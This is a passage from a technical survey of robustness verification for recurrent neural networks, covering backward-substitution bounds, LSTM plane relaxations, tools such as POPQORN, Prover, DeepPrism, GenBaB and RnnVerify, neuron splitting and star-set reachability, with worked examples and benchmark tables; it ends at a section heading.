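The right-hand side has the same form as before, with $h_1$ in place of $h_2$ and $c_1 = \Lambda_2 H$ as its row of coefficients. Repeating the substitution with lines for $z_1$ gives

$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_1 H h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda_t W x_t + \Lambda_t b + c_t\delta_t\right) + d$$

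Only the inputs still vary. If each entry of $x_t$ can differ from its recorded value $\hat x_t$ by at most ε, the smallest value of $\Lambda_t W x_t$ is the number $\Lambda_t W \hat x_t - \varepsilon\|\Lambda_t W\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values.

For an example with numbers, take a network with two hidden neurons that start at 0:

$$u_t = \tanh(u_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad v_t = \tanh(u_{t-1})$$

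The final values $u_2$ and $v_2$ are the scores of two classes. The recorded inputs are 0 and 1, and each can change by 0.4. The state $u_1$ then lies in [−0.38, 0.38], and valid lines for the three activations are

$$u_1 \le 0.95x_1 + 0.01, \qquad v_2 \le 0.95u_1 + 0.01, \qquad u_2 \ge 0.47(u_1 + x_2) + 0.10$$

Subtracting the second line from the third gives $u_2 - v_2 \ge -0.48u_1 + 0.47x_2 + 0.09$. The coefficient of $u_1$ is negative, so the upper line for $u_1$ applies, and the bound becomes $-0.456x_1 + 0.47x_2 + 0.085$. Its smallest value, at $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, is 0.18, so the classifier always picks the first class. The true minimum of $u_2 - v_2$ is 0.39.

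Interval bounds fail on this example. They give $u_2$ at least 0.22 and $v_2$ at most 0.36, so their lower bound on the margin is about −0.15. Backward substitution also fails, with a lower bound of −0.18, if it bounds the two scores separately and compares the results, because $u_1$ can then be low for one score and high for the other. Ko et al. and Lin and Hong state the test with separate bounds, whereas Ryou et al. bound the difference directly.

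Bounding an LSTM requires planes as well as lines, and the coefficients pass back through both the hidden state and the cell state. The plane for the output product replaces $h_t$ with a linear function of the output gate's input and the cell state $c_t$. Two more planes replace $c_t$, one for the forget gate times the old cell state and one for the input gate times the candidate. The inputs to all the gates are linear in $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, so the verifier can collect the coefficients of $x_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ and repeat the process at the previous step.

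### How errors grow from step to step

Intervals can lose precision even in a network with no activation functions. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, both between −1 and 1, and each time step rotates it by 45 degrees:

$$h' = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}h$$

After one step, each entry can be as large as √2. The corners of the square now lie on the axes, so only one entry can reach √2 at a time. Intervals cannot represent this constraint, so the next step starts from a larger square in which both entries can reach √2 together. Rotating that square widens the bounds by another factor of √2. After ten steps the bounds are $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$ times too wide. The true range is again −1 to 1, because ten rotations of 45 degrees amount to a full turn plus a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself.

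Backward substitution multiplies the ten matrices before applying any ranges. Their product is a rotation by 90 degrees, which gives a bound of exactly 1. Backward substitution therefore loses no precision on linear steps, however many there are.

The bounds do lose precision at activation functions and products, because the line or plane at each one leaves a gap. A gap at step 1 passes through the weights of every later step, fading if the network forgets quickly and persisting if it remembers. Gaps also widen the ranges from which the verifier draws the next lines, and lines fit worse on wider ranges. For example, the closest parallel lines that enclose tanh and have the same slope as the straight line between the curve's endpoints are 0.015 apart on [−0.4, 0.4] and 0.097 apart on [−0.8, 0.8], more than six times as much for twice the range.

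Ryou and colleagues tested an LSTM that reads an MNIST image in seven slices. They allowed changes to one slice at a time and computed the certified radius for each. The radius was smaller for earlier slices because their errors pass through more steps.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

The derivation assumed a known range for every $z_t$. The verifier can compute these ranges with the same backward method, treating each entry of $z_t$ as if it were the output. For step t this means substituting back through all the earlier steps. Over T steps this takes about 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 substitutions, which is 10 for four steps, 105 for fourteen and 5,050 for a hundred. A single forward pass with intervals would need only T operations, but it would be subject to the rotation effect.

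Ko and colleagues' timings fit this picture only roughly. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples took about 4 hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with fourteen, six times as long. Between the two lengths, the number of planes grows by a factor of 3.5 and the number of substitutions by a factor of 10.5, so computing the planes probably took much of the time.

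### Choosing the planes, from POPQORN to DeepPrism

The main verifiers for LSTM classifiers differ mostly in how they choose planes. POPQORN treats the choice as an optimisation problem with constraints and solves it by gradient descent, once for each plane. Ko and colleagues tested it on twelve plain networks and LSTMs that read MNIST pictures in 4, 7 or 14 slices. They compared the certified radius with the size of the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the label. The true limit lies somewhere between the two. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the averages were:

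| Time steps | Certified radius | Radius found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The certified radius halves between 4 and 14 steps, while the change needed for the attack to succeed grows slightly. The longer networks do not seem more fragile, so the shrinking radius is probably due mainly to relaxation error.

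Ko and colleagues also applied the method to English questions, where each word is one time step. The words with the smallest certified radius tended to be those that determine the answer, such as "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a place.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the gradient search with formulas for the planes, worked out case by case according to the ranges of x and y. The method passes a zonotope forward through the network. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. Because quantities share these terms, the zonotope records how they are related, and linear steps, including rotations, are exact. But the zonotope requires the two planes around each product to be parallel. Every nonlinear operation also adds new error terms, so the sums get longer as the sequence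 does.

Du and colleagues tested eight plain recurrent networks and nine LSTMs that classify digits from pen strokes, and certified a larger radius than POPQORN in every case. On a plain network, their radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. They also certified networks against changes to all time steps at once, which gave smaller radii than changes to a single step.

When comparing results, it matters whether a proof covers changes to one frame, meaning one item of the sequence, or to all frames. An all-frame proof also covers one-frame attacks, but a one-frame proof does not cover an attacker who changes several. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) overstates the limits of earlier certificates when it describes them as covering one-frame attacks only, since the formulas in POPQORN include an ε term for every time step. Its own method intersects two zonotopes at each operation,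 and it certified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as a single zonotope did.

**Prover**, by Ryou and colleagues, was the first tool to use planes chosen for the particular proof. To find an initial plane, it samples 100 points from the box and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies below the surface at those points and has the smallest total distance to it. The plane may cut through the surface between the sample points, so Prover computes the largest violation exactly and shifts the plane down by that amount to make it sound. The largest violation can occur only at a corner of the box or where a derivative is zero, and for σ(x)·tanh(y) the second condition reduces to polynomial equations.

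Prover then repeats the sampling on four triangles, made by cutting the box along each diagonal. This gives five planes in total, all valid on the whole box. Any weighted average of these planes is also valid if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Prover uses gradient descent to adjust the weights for every product in the network, aiming to raise the lower bound on the margin. In the example above, this would let it move between 0.38y and 0.145x + 0.67y − 0.29, depending on how the later layers use the product.

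On the seven-slice MNIST network, Prover took 65 seconds per picture with a single optimised plane and 348 with weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160. Both versions of Prover also certified larger changes to the input than POPQORN did. Weighted planes helped most in deep networks. For pictures in four slices and ε = 0.01, Ryou and colleagues certified 89% of inputs with single planes and 91% with weighted planes on a one-layer LSTM, compared with 65% and 95% on a three-layer LSTM. Using seven slices instead of four cut the one-layer result for weighted planes from 91% to 63%.

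Prover was also the first verifier to certify LSTMs that classify speech. One network recognises spoken digits in recordings that average 14.7 time steps. The proof covers changes to the raw sound, so Prover also needs bounds for the squares and logarithms that turn sound into the network's inputs. With changes up to −80 decibels, or one ten-thousandth of the signal's peak, single planes certified 70% of the recordings. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the bounds on the squares and logarithms with intervals, the share fell to 20%. A second network, with 35 possible words, was harder to certify. Weighted planes certified 46% of its recordings with changes up to −100 decibels, which is ten times smaller. Each of these recordings requires bounds on 34 separate margins, and each margin may need up to 100 rounds of gradient descent.

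**DeepPrism** changes the goal of the linear program. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimise the volume enclosed by the two planes and the four sides of the box, plus a penalty for surface area. The volume is the area of the box times the distance between the planes at the centre, so they don't need to average over sample points. In practice, the penalty measures how far each plane's corners differ in height from its centre. Volume gets a weight of 0.674 and the penalty the rest, a split they found by trying values in steps of 0.001. The two lower planes in the earlier example tie on volume, and the penalty favours the flatter one, 0.38y.

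Each term in Lin and colleagues' formula, and each constraint, involves only one of the two planes, so the program splits into independent halves for the upper and lower planes. They argue that it chooses the planes together, whereas Prover chooses them separately, but the improvement more likely comes from the preference for flatter planes and from a goal that does not depend on random samples.

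The improvement is large on MNIST. With one pair of planes per product and ε = 0.012, the three tools certified the following numbers of pictures out of 100:

| Time steps | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

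DeepPrism took slightly longer than Prover, for instance 1.8 seconds instead of 1.5 in the first row. On speech it certified at most three percentage points more. On film reviews, where the changes apply to the numbers that represent each word, it certified between 1 and 11 points more.

The difference between the two tools mostly disappears when both use several weighted planes, which Lin and colleagues attribute to gradient descent making up for a worse starting point. The number of planes can matter more. On the two-layer network with four time steps and ε = 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72 pictures with planes from four triangles and 96 with planes from 16 rectangles, though the rectangles took a little over twice as long. On networks with one layer, the same change raised the count from 70 to 72 with four time steps and from 20 to 32 with seven. If the proof still fails, the verifier can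 split a hidden neuron's range in two and prove each part separately, which also narrows the ranges at every later step.

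## Splitting hidden neurons at chosen time steps

A verifier can split a hidden neuron's range in two and prove the property separately for each part. This is sound because the two parts together cover every possible value. Within each part the activation function is closer to a straight line, which makes the bounds tighter. In June 2026, Lin and Hong adapted this technique to recurrent networks. Because a recurrent neuron takes a new value at each time step, the verifier has to choose a time step as well as a neuron to split.

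The verifier starts with POPQORN's bounds. If these do not prove that the label is stable, it looks for a neuron whose activation input z, at some time step, has a range [l, u] with both negative and positive values. It splits that range into [l, 0] and [0, u]. On each part, a ReLU is exactly linear, and linear bounds fit tanh and sigmoid more closely. The verifier then recomputes the ranges at all later time steps, once for each part, and bounds the output again. If the bounds on a part still do not prove stability, the verifier splits another neuron within that part.

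### Why an early split helps most

In the earlier accumulator example, with three inputs whose sum is at most 4, the task was to prove that the state at step 3 stays below 7. The triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 7.75, which is too loose to prove this. The table shows the bound after a single split at 0, which is the larger of the bounds for the two parts.

| Time step of the split | Bound if later ranges stay the same | Bound if the verifier recomputes later ranges |
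|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.125 | 7.125 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

Of the three splits, only the one at step 1 proves the property, and it does so only when the ranges are recomputed. This split is the same as the branch on $a_1$ in the mixed-integer program. In the part where $x_1$ is at most 0, the range of the ReLU input shrinks from [−3, 6] to [−3, 3] at step 2 and from [−3, 9] to [−3, 6] at step 3, so the lines that bound the ReLU fit it more closely at both steps. Step 3 is the last step, so a split there cannot tighten any later ranges. Without recomputation, the split at step 1 is the worst of the three.

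### Which neurons to split

A network with 16 hidden units has 512 candidates for splitting over 32 time steps, and each split can double the number of parts. Lin and Hong rank the candidates with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from individual quantities. They use gradients and randomly perturbed copies of the input to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the correct class's score at each time step. Among the candidates whose range crosses zero, they keep the five with the largest contributions, positive or negative. The verifier splits these in order of time, because earlier splits can tighten the bounds at more time steps. It makes at most 31 splits, enough to split all five neurons in every part (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

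This ranking measures a neuron's influence on the output but not its looseness, so a neuron can rank high even if its range is so narrow that splitting it gains almost nothing. The ranking also ignores the wrong classes' scores, although the proof depends on the margin between those scores and the correct class's score. Lin and Hong leave to future work a rule that predicts the gain in margin.

### Where to split a curved function

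Zero is the right split point for a ReLU because both parts become linear. Tanh and sigmoid have no such point, so Lin and Hong choose the split point p that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines:

$$A(p) = \int_l^p g_{l,p}(z)\,dz + \int_p^u g_{p,u}(z)\,dz$$

Here $g_{a,b}(z)$ is the distance at z between the upper and lower lines that the verifier fits on the range [a, b]. Take tanh on [−1, 4], with parallel lines that have the slope of the line between the curve's endpoints:

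| Split point | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| none | 4.11 |
| 0 | 2.23 |
| 1.5 (the middle) | 0.80 |
| 1.1 (the best) | 0.68 |

Tanh is nearly straight around 0 and nearly flat above 2, so the best split is close to the bend between these two regions. The same reasoning applies to sigmoid, which is a shifted and stretched tanh.

Lin and Hong argue that this rule never loosens the relaxation, because the search for p includes the endpoints l and u, and splitting at an endpoint is the same as not splitting. This ensures that the area doesn't increase, but the margin may still get worse. As with the two lower planes for σ(x)·tanh(y), the lines with the smallest area are not always the best ones for a particular output.

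### Results on plain networks and LSTMs

Lin and Hong used the first 50 test samples in each setting. They increased the radius, which is the maximum Euclidean length of the change allowed at each time step, from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001. They tried splitting at the first radius where the plain bounds failed, and counted a sample as recovered if the split bounds verified it at that radius. For most samples the plain bounds had already succeeded at a slightly smaller radius, so a recovery can mean a gain of only 0.001.

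For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they cut each image into 8, 12, 24 or 32 pieces and fed the network one piece per time step. The table shows how many of the samples for which plain bounds failed were recovered.

| Time steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 128 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
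| 12 | 16 of 47 | 22 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Recovery fell as sequences got longer, from 114 of 190 samples at 8 steps to 51 of 200 at 32 across the four ReLU networks, which had 16 to 128 units. Lin and Hong attribute this to the fixed budget of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error when error builds up over more steps. With 16 units, five neurons are 4% of the candidates at 8 steps and 1% at 32. The smallest ReLU network fits this explanation less well, since its whole decline happened between 8 and 12 steps. The result for each network size and sequence length comes from one trained network and at most 50 samples, so small differences could be chance.

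On pen-stroke sequences of 30 to 45 steps, splitting recovered between 5 and 20 samples for the 16-unit ReLU networks and at most 3 for the 128-unit tanh networks. It always took longer than plain bounds. The extra time was greater for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier has to fit new lines in every part for tanh, whereas a split ReLU neuron becomes exact.

Lin and Hong used the area rule to split the sigmoid and tanh gates of the LSTMs, which had 4 to 32 hidden units and read MNIST digits in up to seven steps. Across the four network sizes, splitting recovered 112 of 176 samples at two steps and 42 of 200 at seven. For the network with 8 units, the counts were 38 of 49 and 15 of 50. Lin and Hong point out that each time step adds four more gate relaxations. Splitting a gate's input also narrows the range of the product that the gate enters, but does not make the product linear.

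### GenBaB and the splitting of any nonlinear function

Verifiers for feed-forward networks have long combined splitting and bounding in a method called branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends this method from ReLU to other nonlinear functions, including the products in an LSTM. Its tool, GenBaB, can split any quantity that enters a nonlinear function. In an LSTM, for example, the cell state enters both the tanh that produces the hidden state and the product with the next forget gate, so splitting it once tightens the bounds on both.

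GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the output bound after each candidate split. It avoids a full calculation by reusing linear bounds stored in the first run, which link each neuron directly to the input. Unlike SHAP, the estimate reflects both how much a neuron matters and how loose its bounding lines are. GenBaB chooses the split point by minimising the same area as Lin and Hong, but it does this in advance for a grid of ranges and looks up the nearest one during the proof. Building this table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, and it can be reused for every input to that network.

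Unlike the other method, GenBaB updates only the range of the split neuron after a split, as in the middle column of the accumulator table. Each split therefore takes little computation, and a graphics processor can handle many parts at once, but an early split is much less useful because it doesn't tighten the ranges of later neurons.

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs. They allowed a change of 0.01 per pixel for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they also removed images that simple bounds could already verify or that an attack could break. The table shows how many images each method verified.

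| Network | Prover | Shi and colleagues' bounds without splitting | GenBaB | Images that no attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Most of the gain over Prover came from better initial bounds. Splitting proved only 2 of the 16 undecided images on MNIST, and 4 of 84 and 5 of 91 on the CIFAR-10 networks. The products and the repeated passage of errors through time are more likely to explain these small gains than curved functions alone, because the same method raised the number of images proved from 28 to 58 on a feed-forward network with sigmoid activations. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

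Lin and Hong's LSTM with 7 steps and 32 units has the same shape as the MNIST network in the table, and splitting recovered 8 of its 50 samples. But their test is easier because it applies splitting just past the radius where plain bounds stop working, whereas Shi and colleagues fix the radius in advance. The two tests also measure input changes differently. DeepPrism also divides a gate's box into smaller regions, but it blends the resulting planes into one bound instead of creating separate subproblems.

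A shared benchmark would allow a direct comparison. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, but none of the competition's 25 benchmarks with a listed network type uses recurrent networks. Even the benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over time uses convolutional networks. Five other benchmarks have no listed network type. Ladner and colleagues describe one of them, a set of image classifiers that are also convolutional. The organisers had not yet obtained descriptions of the other four. Two are variants of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark whose standard networks are feed-forward, and the other two are on adaptive cruise control and a task named "smart turn multimodal".

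### What unlimited splitting can prove

With a fixed horizon, a ReLU network has finitely many neurons to split, and after the last split the network is linear on every part. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the search can still end undecided if the verifier ignores the conditions that define each part.

Suppose two neurons at the same time step compute u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 0.5), with x in [−1, 1], and we want to prove that v − u never exceeds 0.2. Splitting both neurons gives one part where u is off and v is on, so v − u = x − 0.5. This reaches 0.5 over the whole input range, which exceeds the limit, and no ReLU remains to split. But the part is empty, because u is off only if x ≤ 0 and v is on only if x ≥ 0.5. Xu and colleagues use fast bounds for most of the search and solve a linear program when the search gets stuck. The linear program includes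 the split conditions, so it detects empty parts, which makes the method complete.

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the conditions into the fast bounds themselves, and GenBaB uses the same technique. In the example, −x is at least 0 wherever u is off, so adding β·(−x) to the right-hand side, for any β ≥ 0, keeps the upper bound valid:

$$v - u \;\le\; x - 0.5 - \beta x$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 for every x, which proves the property on this part. A verifier can find a good β by gradient descent.

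Lin and Hong allow at most 32 parts, but a network with 16 units and 8 steps can need up to 2¹²⁸, so their method, though sound, is incomplete.

No finite number of splits makes a sigmoid or tanh linear, but splitting steadily tightens the bounds, since halving a short range cuts the gap between the bounding lines to about a quarter. If the smallest true margin is above zero, enough splits in every neuron will prove it, provided the verifier keeps the split conditions. If it is below zero, a fine enough search of the inputs will find a counterexample. If it is exactly zero, the bounds can approach zero forever without settling whether the two scores tie.

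In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved the link mentioned in the first section between exact verification of such networks and Tarski's exponential function problem. They also reduced verification to computing the range of a network's output, which is NP-complete if the answer may be off by a small tolerance. For an LSTM at a fixed horizon, a verifier can therefore aim for a reliable answer unless the margin is within that tolerance of zero.

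## Speaker-recognition networks and bounds that grow with time

Unrolling, backward substitution and neuron splitting all take more work as the sequence gets longer, and a speech recording can have hundreds of time steps. Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify, which replaces the hidden state's history with bounds that depend on the time step, so its feed-forward queries stay the same size however long the sequence is. They test it on the speaker-recognition task from the first section, checking whether small changes to the input can raise the runner-up's score above the winner's at the final step.

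### The snapshot network

RnnVerify builds a feed-forward network that computes a single time step without fixing which step it is. Jacoby and colleagues call it the snapshot network, and construct it in four steps:

1. A memory unit holds a hidden neuron's value from the previous time step. Each memory unit becomes an ordinary input m, connected with the same weights as before.
2. The time step t becomes one more input. No neuron uses it, but the constraints can refer to it.
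3. The input condition gains the constraint 1 ≤ t ≤ T, where T is the horizon, and a pair of bounds $\alpha_l(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u(t-1)$ for each memory unit.
4. The set of bad outputs stays the same.

The bounds use t − 1 because the memory unit at step t holds the state after t − 1 steps. At step 1 they force m to be 0, the correct initial value.

The snapshot network has only one more neuron than the recurrent network, whatever the horizon. The verifier treats t as a real number, so it also considers times such as 2.5 that never occur. The bounds also usually allow some values of m that the network never produces at time t. These extra cases cannot make a proof wrong, so the property holds if the verifier finds no violation. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may occur only in the extra cases.

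### Two queries for the accumulator

Suppose the accumulator's output is bad when its state is 16 or more, and the horizon is five steps. The proposed bound is m ≤ 3(t − 1), and the snapshot network computes h = ReLU(m + x).

The induction query tests whether the bound carries over from one step to the next. The verifier searches for values with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, t ≥ 1 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) that make h greater than 3t, the bound on the memory unit at step t + 1. No such values exist, because m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. Since the bound also holds at step 1, it holds at every step.

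To test the output property, the verifier adds the constraint t ≤ 5 to the bound and searches for h ≥ 16. The largest possible h is 3·4 + 3 = 15, so the search fails and the property holds.

Each query contains one ReLU. For a horizon of 500 steps it would still contain one, while an unrolled network would contain 500.

The property query proves the property only if the induction query also succeeds. With the false bound m ≤ 2(t − 1), the property query would also succeed, since h would be at most 2·4 + 3 = 11. The induction query would fail at t = 1, where m = 0 and x = 3 give h = 3, above the limit of 2.

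The construction also accepts input ranges that change linearly with time, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t, and properties of a single time step. Speaker recognition needs a single-step property because it uses only the scores at the final step.

### Searching for a slope

For a network with one memory unit, RnnVerify can find the upper slope by binary search. If a slope fails the induction query, the bound is too tight and the search moves up. If it passes but the property query fails, the bound is too loose and the search moves down. For the accumulator, starting with slopes between −16 and 16, the search goes as follows:

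| Slope | Induction query | Property query | Slopes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | not needed | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | passes | fails, allows 35 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | passes | fails, allows 19 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | fails | not needed | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | passes | passes, allows 15 | search ends |

Any slope of at least 3 passes the induction query, and any slope below 3.25 proves the property. The search stops without a proof when the remaining range is narrower than a preset tolerance. This happens if the property is false, but it can also happen if the property is true and no linear bound can prove it.

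For some networks, no slope α passes the induction check. Suppose a neuron multiplies its state by 1.2 and then adds an input of up to 3. At t = 6 the induction query requires 1.2·5α + 3 ≤ 6α, which simplifies to 3 ≤ 0. The state after six steps is at most about 30, so a true linear bound exists over that range, but one-step induction cannot prove it.

### Slopes that depend on each other

Memory units in the same layer feed into one another, so their bounds interact. The following example is adapted from Jacoby and colleagues. Two neurons start at 0 and receive the same input x between −3 and 3, and the horizon is three steps:

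$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - x), \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-u + v + x)$$

Both lower slopes are 0. With an upper slope of 8 for u and 0 for v, the bound on u passes its check, because 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on v fails, because an input of 3 raises v from 0 to 3. Raising the slope of v to 3 fixes that bound, since 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. But u depends on v, so the bound on u now fails. At t = 3, u can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, which is more than 24. The slope of u has to rise to 9.

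To avoid adjusting slopes one at a time, RnnVerify finds them all together with a mixed-integer linear program. The slopes are the unknowns. If t were also unknown, the product of slope and time would not be linear, so the program contains a separate copy of the constraints for each t from 1 to T. It minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes. In the example, the constraints on the two upper slopes reduce to

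$$\alpha_v \ge 3, \qquad \alpha_u \ge \alpha_v (t-1) + 3 \quad \text{for } t = 1, 2, 3$$

and the minimum is $\alpha_v = 3$ and $\alpha_u = 9$. The solver either returns valid slopes or shows that none exist. If the property query then fails, RnnVerify adds constraints that force every bound to be slightly tighter and solves the program again, up to a preset number of rounds.

This program grows with the horizon, so RnnVerify is not fully independent of sequence length. But each program covers only one recurrent layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck. For very long sequences, they suggest including only some of the time steps and relying on the induction query to detect a bad result.

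With several recurrent layers, the tool bounds the first layer and uses its bounds to find bounds for the next, so errors add up. Jacoby and colleagues give the example of a second neuron that sums the accumulator's states, and bound its memory unit by 9(t − 1) over five steps. The bound is true, since the largest sum is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45, but they derive it by summing over the steps, and it would not pass the induction query. At t = 4 it allows a stored value of 27, although the real value is at most 18. The accumulator can add 12, and the total of 39 exceeds the limit of 36 at t = 5. The smallest slope that passes for every t up to 5 is 15, which allows a state of 75 at the fifth step instead of 45.

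### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks. Each takes 40 numbers per time step and has one or two recurrent layers with two to eight units, followed by five memoryless layers of 32 neurons each and an output for each of the 20 speakers. They chose 25 random input vectors and tested every horizon from 2 to 20, for a total of 2,850 queries.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive, so those networks may or may not be vulnerable. The median time was 5.4 seconds, the mean 49 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. The tool spent 85% of its time on induction queries, so a faster feed-forward verifier would speed it up. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved at four of the horizons.

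| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to their bounds, which grow with t while the values in the network usually don't grow much. For the network with eight units in one layer, almost no proofs were still succeeding by the fourth step. Its bounds probably loosen more because each unit's bound must allow for the worst case of the other seven.

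The comparison between RnnVerify and unrolling used a smaller network that RNSVerify, the unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues, could handle. Both tools proved every query up to 20 steps. At 180 steps, RnnVerify needed 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

Jacoby and colleagues tested the network on inputs much simpler than speech. Each input repeated the same vector at every time step, with changes of up to 0.01 that could differ from step to step. A voice changes constantly, so the proofs do not cover real recordings. Constant inputs also suit the method because the snapshot network has a single description of the input for all time steps. For a real recording, that description would need either a range wide enough to cover every frame or extra neurons to encode how the range changes over time.

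### A true limit that a growing bound cannot prove

The leaky accumulator, h' = ReLU(0.5h + x) with x between 0 and 1, shows how loose a growing bound can be. The first input can raise the state from 0 to 1, so the slope must be at least 1. A slope of 1 passes the induction query, because 0.5(t − 1) + 1 is at most t whenever t is at least 1. The best linear bound is therefore m ≤ t − 1.

| Time step | Largest true value of m | Bound on m |
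|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 20 | just under 2 | 19 |

With this bound, the new state in the snapshot network can be as large as 0.5(t − 1) + 1. This limit is 4.5 at eight steps, so RnnVerify can prove that the state stays below 5 for horizons of up to eight steps. At nine steps the limit is exactly 5 and the proof fails, although the actual state always stays below 2.

Unless a unit never becomes active, no bound of this form can prove that its state stays within a fixed limit c for unlimited time. If the slope α is positive, the bound allows a stored state above c at every time step later than 1 + c/α, so the verifier always finds an apparent violation. If α is 0, the bound holds only if the unit never rises above its initial value of 0.

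The induction query for the accumulator has no upper limit on t, so it proves the growing bound h ≤ 3t at every future step.

The snapshot network would also work with bounds that do not grow. If the bound included a constant, as in m ≤ α(t − 1) + β, the leaky accumulator could use α = 0 and β = 2. This is the inductive invariant [0, 2] from the first section, and it proves every limit above 2 at every horizon. The bound would still be linear, so feed-forward verifiers would accept it. In a larger network the constants would interact just as the slopes do, and there may be no box-shaped invariant. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti prove fixed limits for a pole-balancing agent with k-induction, which assumes that the limit has held for several consecutive steps instead of one.

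### Star sets

For a finite horizon, a verifier can avoid growing bounds by computing the reachable set of hidden states at each step. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, do this with star sets. A star set contains all points of the form

$$c + a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_k v_k \qquad \text{with } C a \le d$$

where c is a centre, the $v_i$ are fixed vectors and the multipliers $a_i$ satisfy linear constraints. A zonotope is the special case where each multiplier ranges independently between −1 and 1. The additional constraints allow a star set to represent any bounded convex region with flat sides. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

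At each time step, the verifier multiplies the star set of the previous hidden state by the recurrent weights and the star set of the inputs by the input weights, then adds the two resulting sets. Their sum contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. The addition is exact because the input at each step varies independently of earlier inputs. The verifier computes it by joining the two lists of multipliers and keeping all their constraints, so the current state remains linked to every earlier input.

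The exact method handles an unstable ReLU by splitting the star set in two. One part has the constraint that the ReLU's input is at least 0 and stays as it is. The other has the opposite constraint, and its value for that neuron becomes 0. For the leaky accumulator no ReLU is ever unstable, so one star set is enough. After 20 steps the state is

$$h_{20} = x_{20} + 0.5\,x_{19} + 0.25\,x_{18} + \dots$$

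and a linear program finds its largest value, which is about 1.999998. For the accumulator, every star set splits at every step, so there are 2ᵗ of them after t steps, or about a million after 20. Together they cover only the interval [0, 3t].

With n hidden units, the exact method can produce up to 2ⁿᵀ star sets over T steps. If none of them intersects the set of bad outputs, the property holds. For any that do, the verifier can use the multipliers to compute the full set of input sequences that cause a violation. The method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks at a fixed horizon.

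The approximate method keeps a single star set. For each unstable ReLU it adds a new multiplier and the three constraints of the triangle relaxation. The triangle depends on the range of the ReLU's input, which the verifier can compute precisely with two linear programs or estimate quickly from the limits on the multipliers. A setting called the relaxation factor determines the share of neurons that get only the quick estimate.

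### How star sets compare with RnnVerify and unrolling

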